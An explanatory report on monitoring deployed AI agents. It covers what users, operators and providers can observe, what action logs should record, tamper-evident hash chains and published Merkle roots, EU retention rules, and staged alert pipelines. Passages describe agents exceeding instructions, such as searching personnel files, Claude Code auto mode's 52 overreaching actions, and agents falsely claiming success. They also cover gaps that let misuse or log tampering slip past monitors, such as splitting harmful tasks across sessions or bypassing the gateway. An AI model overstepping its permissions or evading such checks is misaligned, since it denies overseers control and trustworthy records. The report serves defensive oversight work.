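# Monitoring deployed AI agents: usage logs, sampled audits and privacy-preserving records

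## What can be observed about a deployed AI agent, and by whom?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other software or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies now let agents work on real customer accounts and software, and monitoring means finding out what the agents do there. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system that has gone into at least partial operation. The report adds that common terminology in the field is still at an early stage.

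Much of the existing terminology comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which uses "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper describes three ways to get this information. Agent identifiers show that an interaction involves an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, so that someone can still stop it. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs so that people can reconstruct events later. The paper presents these measures as options for further study, some far more intrusive than others, and does not call for adopting them all at once.

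### One session, step by step

For example, a wholesaler's bookkeepers might use an agent. A clerk types a request to find every invoice more than 60 days overdue and send those customers a reminder. The clerk is the user, and the wholesaler is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The AI model belongs to a provider, a company that receives requests through an API (an interface for software rather than people) and processes them on its own computers. The runtime, a program on the wholesaler's machines, passes messages between the clerk and the model and executes the tools.

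1. The runtime sends the provider the wholesaler's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the clerk's message. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to use a tool: here, a query to the accounts database.
2. The runtime runs the query, finds three overdue invoices, and sends the provider the whole exchange so far plus the result. The model returns a call for the reminder template.
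3. The runtime reads that file and sends the longer history. The model returns three tool calls at once, one email for each customer.
4. The runtime sends the emails and reports three confirmations to the provider. The model returns a short summary for the clerk.

One prompt has led to four API requests and five tool calls. Together they form a session, the linked series of messages and tool calls that make up one piece of agent work. The model usually keeps no memory between requests, so the runtime sends the history again each time. The runtime also holds the information that links the four requests.

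Suppose the wholesaler's agents run 100,000 sessions a month on this provider's model. If every session resembled the clerk's, the provider would process 400,000 requests a month and the wholesaler's systems would execute 500,000 tool calls. Reviewing each session for five minutes would take more than 8,300 hours a month, roughly the working time of fifty people. No ordinary business will pay for that, so somebody has to choose which records to keep and which few a person will read.

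### Content and metadata

The content of the session is its text and data: the clerk's words, the customers' names and debts, the template and the emails. Metadata covers the other facts about each event, such as its time, the account, the tool's name and the message's size.

An organisation that uses Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can have it export a log to the organisation's own servers. By default, the log records the length of each prompt but not its text. For each completed tool call, it records the tool's name, how long the call took, whether it succeeded, and the size of its input and result in bytes, but not the arguments. Administrators can choose to include the text. Even without it, every event has one identifier for the session and another for the prompt that triggered it, so the organisation can find every logged event that followed from a single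 prompt.

For the clerk's session, a log of this kind would contain three successful calls to an email tool, each with an input of perhaps a kilobyte. It would contain the same three lines if the clerk had put a private bank account number in the reminders.

Metadata can still reveal a good deal. Claude Code replaces the names users give their own agents and workflows with the word "custom" unless an administrator decides otherwise, presumably because a name can reveal a confidential project. Rao and colleagues relay a related concern that timestamps and details of activity may let a third party work out who the user is, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing.

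### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Monitoring means examining activity, which a company can do without logging it, or storing records of it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging application, where a filter may delete a harmful message as soon as it appears, whether or not the company keeps a chat log. By early 2024, some cloud companies were already selling business customers language models with abuse checks but no logs, an early form of what the industry now calls zero data retention.

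The drawback is that a real-time check has to give a result immediately, so Chan and colleagues think it suits clear rules best, such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on usage. The wholesaler could block any outgoing email that contains an unfamiliar bank account number. It would find it much harder to notice in real time that the agent had begun to chase customers who had already paid. It would find out when the customers complained and someone checked the log, if one had been kept.

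An alert signals that a rule or an automated monitor has found an event or session above a set level of concern. In a triggered audit, staff examine the records more closely after an alert. A sampled audit starts from sessions chosen at random, so it can find problems that nobody had written a rule to detect.

### Who sees what

Chan and colleagues use "deployer" both for a company that serves a complete agent and for one that serves only the underlying model, and they treat inputs and outputs as visible to the deployer by default. When one company serves the model and another runs the agent, "deployer" would cover both, though they can observe quite different things. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to their owners, distinguishes the vendor, which hosts and logs the model, from the operator, whose infrastructure runs the agent's runtime and tools, where the vendor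 cannot see them.

| Party | What it can see of the clerk's session | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | The prompt, the reply and any steps that the interface displays | Steps that the interface hides; colleagues' sessions |
| Operator (the wholesaler) | Everything that passes through the runtime, if it keeps a log | The provider's own checks; what other customers do with the same model |
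| Provider | Four requests, with instructions, history, requested tool calls and returned results | What happened on the wholesaler's machines; which requests form one session |
| Email service | Three messages from a business account | The prompt, the database query and, without an identifier, that an agent was involved |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the operator or the provider hands over | Everything else |

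*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses τ for the trace, the list of all messages so far, and V(e, τ) for the part of it that a party e can see. The user, the agent and the monitor see the full trace, so for them V(e, τ) = τ. A tool sees only the messages it sent or received. Real parties often see less than this test set-up assumes. A coding agent in a terminal may print every command, but the clerk's chat window may well show only a progress bar and then a summary.

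A provider can see a model's tool calls and the results that come back, but it cannot always tell whether the actions took place. If a model calls a tool to send three emails, a test environment with no mail server could return the same confirmations as a working email system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models as agents, had this limit. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were executed, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests. It also could not see whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. The operator can answer such questions from its own systems.

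An outside auditor starts with no access to an agent's records. Chan and colleagues suggest setting the auditor's access by granularity and quantity. The auditor could see summary statistics, records without names, or records that identify the user. The quantity can range from all records, through approved searches, to specified records for which the auditor must give a compelling reason. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a method for an outsider who has no such arrangement. The outsider places content where the agent will probably read it, within a narrow interval of time, and relies on the vendor, which has the logs and knows the accounts, to process an authenticated request.

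Under other arrangements, providers see even less. If an operator combines models from two providers, each provider sees only its own share of the work. If the operator downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, no provider sees anything. According to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers whose models reach users through other companies do not know how people use those models unless a company closer to the users monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and shares what it learns.

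### Single calls without the session

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests to sessions of agent activity, so it studied its API traffic one tool call at a time.

Each call still reached Anthropic with context, and the company's analysis used the system prompt and the conversation history up to that point. In the clerk's session, the fourth request contains nearly everything that happened. But the provider has no reliable identifier for linking one request to the next.

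The customer's account can't serve as that key, because all 400,000 of the wholesaler's monthly requests may arrive under one account. Overlap between histories looks more promising and would probably work for the clerk's four requests, but longer jobs are harder to piece together this way. Claude Code's logs, for example, distinguish requests from the main thread, requests from sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) and requests that condense a history that has grown too long. A sub-agent typically begins with a short history of its own, and condensing replaces old text with new, so requests from the same job may share little text. Unrelated requests can also overlap, because thousands of sessions open with the same system prompt.

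Anthropic can follow a session in its own product, Claude Code, from start to finish, though almost all of those sessions concern software engineering. Its API traffic comes from thousands of customers with all sorts of uses, but the company's data on that traffic did not link calls into sessions. Sampling by the call also skews the API data toward jobs with many calls, because a job with two hundred file edits has a hundred times the weight of a job with two.

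The technology for linking an agent's requests already exists. When an organisation turns on tracing and connects Claude Code directly to Anthropic's API, each request to the model carries a header that links the organisation's record of the event to Anthropic's. The wholesaler could build the same feature into its own runtime, but it could also omit the header or put a new identifier on every request, and the provider would then be unable to link the requests. Because this method depends on the operator's cooperation, it is good enough for research but much less useful for monitoring a customer with something to hide.

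The inability to link requests across sessions matters most for detecting misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* models users who break a harmful task into smaller requests and send each one after the agent has finished the last. A monitor with the full trace can assess these requests together. If the same user starts a new session for each request, a provider that judges requests separately may never consider two of them together, so a detection rate from full traces is a poor guide to what that provider would catch. Anthropic calls for cross-industry work on linking requests in a way that preserves privacy. Privacy is a serious concern because a provider that could link all of the wholesaler's sessions would learn a great deal about how the wholesaler runs its business.

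### What the records are for

How much these gaps matter depends on why someone is monitoring. Rao and colleagues distinguish six categories of monitoring, which they acknowledge overlap: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For agents, it is more practical to ask what could go wrong and which record would reveal it.

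A person may misuse the agent, as when the clerk uses it to redirect payments to a private account. The evidence is in the content, perhaps across several sessions in a week, so an investigator needs the text and a way to tell that the same person was behind all of it. The wholesaler can identify its own clerk, but only the provider is in a position to notice the same scheme at forty customers.

An agent may also exceed its instructions when the user has done nothing wrong. For example, it might look for a customer's missing email address in personnel files that nobody had restricted. Every step succeeds, and the log shows no errors. To recognise the problem, a reviewer has to compare the instruction, the permissions and the action. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, guidance for companies that run agents, therefore advises them to log permissions along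 with each tool's name, arguments and outputs. The operator holds most of this information.

Ordinary faults such as failed calls, long delays and repeated attempts appear in metadata, and an engineer can often trace their cause without seeing a customer's name. Metadata doesn't reveal faults that look like successes, such as a reminder sent on last year's template with last year's bank details.

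Researchers studying how agents are used need records of many sessions, and may need them for a long time, but they rarely need to know whose sessions they were. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job candidates. A bias in its choices may show only across many companies, long after each session seemed normal. The agent may no longer be running by then, so they conclude that some logs will have to be kept longer than the agents they describe. Misuse investigators, however, need full text and names. An operator that used a single log for every purpose would therefore store its customers' debts and its clerks' words for years, mostly to answer questions that counts without names could answer.

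## What should an action log record, and how is tampering detected?

Suppose a month after the clerk's session, one of the three customers tells the wholesaler that it has already paid. The reminder email had asked for payment to a bank account ending in 9035, but the wholesaler's account ends in 4471. The wholesaler has to find out where the wrong number came from. It can do so only if the agent's log recorded the right facts about that email and nobody has changed them since.

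### The fields of one entry

A useful log entry for the email might look like this:

```
time         2026-09-07 09:14:22.417 UTC
session      7f3c, prompt 1, tool call 4
identity     clerk 17 > wholesaler > reminder agent > email tool
instruction  "Remind everyone more than 60 days overdue.
             For customer 208, use account 9035."
tool         send_email
parameters   to: customer 208; amount: 1,240; pay to: 9035
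result       mail server accepted message 5581
permission   rule 12 (known customers) allowed it; no human approval
versions     model 4.1; agent 2.3; reminder template 6
previous     hash of the entry for tool call 3
```

The wholesaler can answer its question from the instruction field, which shows that the clerk asked for account 9035. Without that field, the wholesaler could not rule out that the agent had copied the number from an old file, or that an outsider had planted it in a document the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection. To investigate a planted instruction, the wholesaler would also need a list of what the agent had read. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that records each source the agent retrieved, with a hash (a short fingerprint) of its contents. The system deliberately omits the model's reasoning,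 because reasoning varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

The identity field needs more than one name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five layers of parties whose authority may matter: the user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool. A valid password for the email service doesn't show whether the clerk had any right to redirect payments. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), existing authorisation software typically reduces this chain of parties to the most recent caller. The wholesaler's log would then name only the reminder agent, so any of the bookkeepers could have been behind the email.

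*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that help assess how well a log records the tool, its parameters and its result. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that survive for each recorded action. A metadata-only log of the clerk's session has full coverage but low fidelity, because it omits the account number. If the result is missing, the log shows that the agent tried to send an email but not whether the mail server accepted it. The model's request is an unreliable record of the parameters, because the runtime may change a call before executing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore keep the proposed and executed actions in separate fields.

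Times and sequence numbers put events in order. Without them, the wholesaler could not tell whether a manager approved the email before or after it went out. But order doesn't establish cause. The agent requested all three emails at once, so the first one to finish did not influence the second. The flight recorder can tag calls that ran at the same time, so that an investigator does not assume that one caused another.

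The permission field matters most for checking rules. Suppose the wholesaler requires a manager's approval for any email with an unfamiliar bank account number. When an auditor checks a log against such a rule, Nian and colleagues allow for three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. Let π be the rule, F the set of fields needed to check it, and L the log. If even one field in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide π, then π(L) = ⊥ (undecidable). Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it means that if the log has no field for approvals, adding more entries will not make the rule checkable.

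Nian and colleagues also give an example in which the final entry is misleading by itself. An agent tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email and tries again, and a person approves it. If the log keeps only the successful email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent rewrote a blocked email and got approval, sent the email on its first attempt without being blocked, or found a way around the block.

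An action log should record the versions of the agent's components, which show whether a fault arrived with an update. The flight recorder stores hashes of the agent's program, its tool wrappers and its skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs). But a provider can change the model on its own servers without changing any of these hashes, so the log also needs a field for the model's version. Without it, the wholesaler could not rerun the session on the same model or find other sessions with the same fault.

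Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and then searched for a particular policy check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured field returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries and compared their system with plain text logs, so an operator that already has a good log database should expect a smaller gain.

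### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, and changing one character of the input produces a completely different value. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

A toy hash function is enough to see how this works on paper. Multiply the stored previous hash by 7, add the account number in the email, and keep the last three digits. If the three reminder emails are the whole log, and the chain starts from 000, they give these values:

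| Entry | Account in the email | Previous hash (stored in the entry) | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4471 | 000 | 471 |
| 2 | 9035 | 471 | 332 |
| 3 | 4471 | 332 | 795 |

For entry 2, the calculation is 7 × 471 + 9035 = 12,332, which leaves 332. Entry 3 stores that value.

Now the clerk gets a password for the log and changes 9035 to 4471, so that entry 2 looks innocent. An auditor recomputes entry 2's hash as 7 × 471 + 4471 = 7,768 and keeps the last three digits, 768. Entry 3 still stores the original hash, 332, so the check fails at that link.

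The clerk can repair the link by changing 332 to 768 in entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from 795 to 847. In a longer log, the clerk would also have to correct every later entry, which a computer can do in moments. Every link is then correct again. Only someone who noted the value 795 beforehand, and kept it where the clerk could not reach it, can prove that the log is false.

The toy function is also weak because an account number of 1035 would give entry 2 the same hash, 332. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and a real chain hashes the whole entry rather than one number.

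### Signatures, storage and outside copies

Nian and colleagues rank log protection from 0 to 3. Level 0 is no protection. Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 is a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

A signature would stop the clerk, who doesn't have the key, but the wholesaler's managers could rewrite the log and sign the new version without being detected, unless someone outside the company already held a signed copy of the old one. The protection offered by append-only storage also depends on who administers it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, but in a dispute between two companies, neither has much reason to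 trust the other's keys or disks.

An outsider could keep a copy of every hash, but with a Merkle tree it needs only one value for a whole batch of entries. The logging system hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, where ‖ means joining two values:

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

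To prove that entry 2 belongs to this batch, the wholesaler gives the auditor entry 2, h₁ and H(h₃ ‖ h₄). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the copy held outside. The other three entries stay with the wholesaler. Commitments designed to hide content also use this property. The proof grows slowly with batch size, from seven hashes for 100 entries to nineteen for all 500,000 of the wholesaler's monthly tool calls.

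The flight recorder combines these methods. It chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them, and links each batch to the one before:

Rₜ = H( Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁ )

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and Rₜ is the 32-byte value that the system publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining log.

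Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer contributes by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They also created forks, in which two internally consistent versions of the history share a beginning and then differ.

| Logging method | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
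|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With published roots | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry held its hash. Merkle trees detected these changes because each tree covers every event in a finished batch, and the last event in the test was at the end of one. In a running log, the newest entries don't have this protection until their batch is finished.

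If an insider might falsify the log, the results for forks are more important than the 90% in the table, which applies to a tamperer who changes an entry and leaves the rest of the chain alone. The clerk who changed entry 2 and corrected everything after it had in effect created a fork, and in the test only the published roots exposed forks.

Tamper protection adds little processing time. The paper reports about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but a plain log takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the system prepares and signs a blockchain transaction whenever a batch closes. A live system could do this in the background. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median time per event. At 512 bytes each, the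 wholesaler's 500,000 monthly entries would take up 256 megabytes, although entries with long tool results would need more.

Publishing the roots costs more, and the amount depends on where the operator publishes them. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the projected fees were $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These projections were based on 100 transactions on a test network and assumed prices. At the lower price, the wholesaler would pay about $11.50 a month and publish a root about every nine minutes. An intruder who took over the logging computer could still rewrite entries made since the last root without contradicting anything published, and could write false entries from then on.

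Other outsiders can hold the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the blockchain with a public transparency log and a timestamping authority, a service that certifies when it received a value. They concede that either may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust, and they did not test their system against these alternatives. The wholesaler presumably already has an auditor, so it could email the auditor the latest root every hour. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents start dealing with each other before the companies have agreed whom to trust.

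### Events that never reached the log

All of these checks test the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or removed entries after the system recorded them. They don't establish that the log is complete, with an entry for every relevant event. If the clerk copies the email password into a small script and sends the false reminder from there, the agent's log will contain no entry for it. The sequence numbers will still have no gap, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives, and the hashes, signatures and published roots will all be correct.

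Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals. Their links between batches can reveal that a whole batch is missing, but not that an event inside a batch never reached the recorder. Nian and colleagues meet a similar problem when they measure how many stages of a job a log covers. If the log has no entry for an approval, nobody may have asked for one, or the system may have failed to record it. They suggest marking the start and end of each stage, so that a start without an end would look suspicious. This would help with crashes and careless programming, but not against someone who leaves out both markers.

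The best practical defence is to make a single gateway the agent's only way to act, and to record every action there. In the wholesaler's case, the gateway would hold the email password, and neither the agent nor the clerk would know it. Nian and colleagues report tests of such a gateway, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and it chains and signs the entries. It does not record the full sequence of people and agents behind a call.

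Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, more than 170 times as much as the flight recorder, because it also sends each call to a separate service and checks it against rules. The delay is still negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, but it also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, the wholesaler would have about 6,000 false alarms a month.

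The agent should not be able to access the recorder or its log files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar systems. All four controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. If such an agent keeps its log among its ordinary files, an attacker who takes control of the agent through a malicious document may be able to edit the log too.

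Outsiders still need a way to check that the operator uses the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, running the gateway in protected hardware that can certify which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator had not replaced the gateway with a version that skips log entries. Someone might still steal the hardware's key or bypass the gateway.

Records from other parties can also help detect tampering, as long as the operator does not control them. If the email service delivered four messages from the reminder agent's account and the log contains three, one entry is missing. An auditor could check the log against bank transfers or database changes in the same way. Many actions, such as reading a file on the wholesaler's own server, leave no such trace.

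### When the log is missing

Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can recover when agents' work survives but the logs do not, for example after someone has pasted several agents' output into one report. Their method has to be in place before the incident. As each agent writes, the system uses a secret key to slightly shift the agent's word choices, which leaves a faint statistical mark in the text. An auditor with the keys can later search for these marks.

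With groups of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The passages it attributed to each agent overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. In a harder test, the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, and the method correctly attributed work to particular agents in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. Other methods scored between 0% and 4.2%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' scores suggest that the test required more than naming one agent. Either way, an investigator could not base an accusation on results this weak.

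Even with a perfect score, the method would recover only a small part of a log. It can show which agent wrote a passage, but not which tools the agent used, what it read or whether anyone approved its actions. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot check compliance with rules or repair a falsified record. The wholesaler might learn that its reminder agent wrote the email to customer 208, but not that the clerk supplied the account number.

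*Auditable Agents* supports its case for better logs with a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. Of these, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are indirect evidence at best, since a project can have insecure tools and good logs, or the reverse. The authors acknowledge that all three tools used to produce their evidence come from their own group, and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

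### Legal duties to keep logs, and to limit them

The EU AI Act will require logs for some agents. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, under which AI can count as high-risk. The wholesaler's reminder agent would probably fall under neither annex, but an agent that screens job applicants would fall under Annex III.

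Article 12 lists specific fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must suit the system's intended purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article also does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions will not satisfy the article where people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures in such work come from confusion about who delegated what, or from someone not checking a result they should have checked. The duty does not apply yet, so no authority has had to rule on this reading.

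Two further articles govern how long companies keep the logs. *Article 19* of the EU AI Act covers "providers", the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they supply the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the matching rule for "deployers", roughly the operators discussed here. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

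These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

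The Omnibus does not change the wording of the three articles, but not every high-risk system will have to follow them from those dates. The Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For some products under Annex I, the European Commission may limit the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

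The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets organisations collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The fields that solved the wholesaler's case, the instruction and the parameters, are also the most likely to contain personal data. The AI Act does not override these limits. Its retention articles make a specific exception for data-protection law, and the Omnibus confirms that the GDPR continues to apply. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on a German data-protection site, treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. An operator that wants to keep personal data for longer will need a reason.

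Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an old entry breaks the link to the next. The flight recorder avoids this problem by storing the content in encrypted form outside the chain. Each chained record holds the time, the tool's name and a hash of the content. If the operator destroys the encryption key for that content, nobody can read it, but the chain still passes every check. However, the system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so the operator can recreate a deleted event key as long as the batch key exists. By the same logic, the operator would have to destroy both the batch key and the master secret that generates it.

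Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, partly because the remaining metadata may still point to a person. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict but have not established which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit. The wholesaler could keep its chained metadata for years and destroy the keys to the emails after six months. If customer 208 complained in the seventh month, the wholesaler could show that its agent had sent three emails that morning and that nobody had altered the record, but not which bank account the emails named.

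## How do logs trigger an alert or a review?

The wholesaler learned about account 9035 from a customer, a month after the email went out. The evidence was already in the log, but without an alert, nobody had a reason to open that session rather than any of the other 99,999. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both produce alerts in stages. Checks that need few resources cover nearly everything, and more resource-intensive checks cover whatever the first ones pick out.

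### The clerk's session in five stages

Suppose the wholesaler had been running such a system on the morning of the clerk's session. The system first applies fixed rules that a program can check without judgement. One rule flags outgoing emails that name a bank account missing from the company's own list. It flags the email to customer 208, but also many harmless emails, such as those naming an account that the company opened last week and hasn't added to the list.

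The matches then go to an automated classifier, a small model that scores events. It compares the clerk's three emails, two with account 4471 and one with 9035, and gives the session a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the wholesaler's threshold of 0.5, so the session goes to the next stage.

A large language model then reads the whole session, from the clerk's instruction to the mail server's confirmations. The session contains evidence that the clerk asked for the odd account for only one customer, and that nothing the agent read explains the request. The model writes a short report that cites the log entries.

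The session also gets a severity level, which determines how soon somebody looks at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that flagged Claude Code sessions were graded from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, a 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. One diverted payment of 1,240 would probably fall in the lower half, but it is still urgent because the wholesaler can prevent the loss only until the customer pays.

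Finally, a manager in the accounts department opens the session. She looks up account 9035 in the payroll records and finds that it belongs to the clerk, which the earlier stages could not have established from the log. If the account had belonged to a sister company, the alert would have been false.

### Why most alerts are false

How much of the manager's time goes to waste depends largely on how rare harmful sessions are. Suppose 100 of the wholesaler's 100,000 monthly sessions are harmful, and the system detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

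true alerts = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alerts = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

share of alerts that are true = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Eleven of every twelve alerts are false, although the system is right about 99% of harmless sessions. In general, let p be the share of sessions that are harmful, R the share of harmful sessions that the system detects (its recall), and F the share of harmless sessions that it flags (its false-positive rate). The share of alerts that are true, called precision, is

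precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

With p at 0.001, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. An operator with too many false alerts therefore gains far more from flagging fewer harmless sessions than from improving recall.

Test results often hide this problem because researchers need plenty of harmful cases to test a monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10% instead of the common F1 score, because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases. That limit is generous for real use, since a 10% rate would give the wholesaler 9,990 false alerts a month.

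*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies, though for detecting false claims of success rather than harmful acts. When it flagged 10% of sessions for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of the sessions contained a false claim. If only one session in a thousand did, and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

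The strongest language-model judge in that study found only 13% of the false claims at the same flag rate. The classifier presumably benefited from training on similar tasks, but an operator should still test a cheap filter before paying for a large model.

### Moving the threshold

The wholesaler can move the classifier's threshold to miss fewer cases but get more false alerts, or the reverse. The detection rates in this table are invented, and the review time is again based on an assumed five minutes per session.

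| Threshold | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged | Cases missed | Harmless sessions read | Alerts that are true | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 38% | 13 hours |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 10 | 999 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.2 | 98% | 5% | 2 | 4,995 | 2% | 424 hours |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system would miss the clerk's session. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 finds 30 more harmful sessions, and reviewers read about 30 extra harmless ones for each. Lowering it again to 0.2 finds eight more, but reviewers read about 500 extra harmless sessions for each.

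In each of those harmless sessions, a reviewer reads about a customer's debts or a colleague's work for no benefit. The language model also processes private content, including sessions that no person will open, so a staged system reduces human reading more than it reduces exposure. Some newer systems are designed to raise an alert without revealing any of the content.

A low threshold may also make reviewers worse at their job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. A manager who finds 98 false alerts in every 100 could easily stop paying close attention too.

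### Before the action or after the session

The wholesaler could run these checks before the email goes out or after the session ends. A check beforehand can prevent the harm, but it delays the agent and can use only the part of the session that has already happened.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a software check of this kind approves the agent's actions in place of the user. Fixed rules allow edits to files inside the project and tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. A language model classifies all other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the quick check blocks an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous.

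Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the excessive actions. Adding the reasoned check illustrated the threshold trade-off, as auto mode then blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the excessive actions. The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

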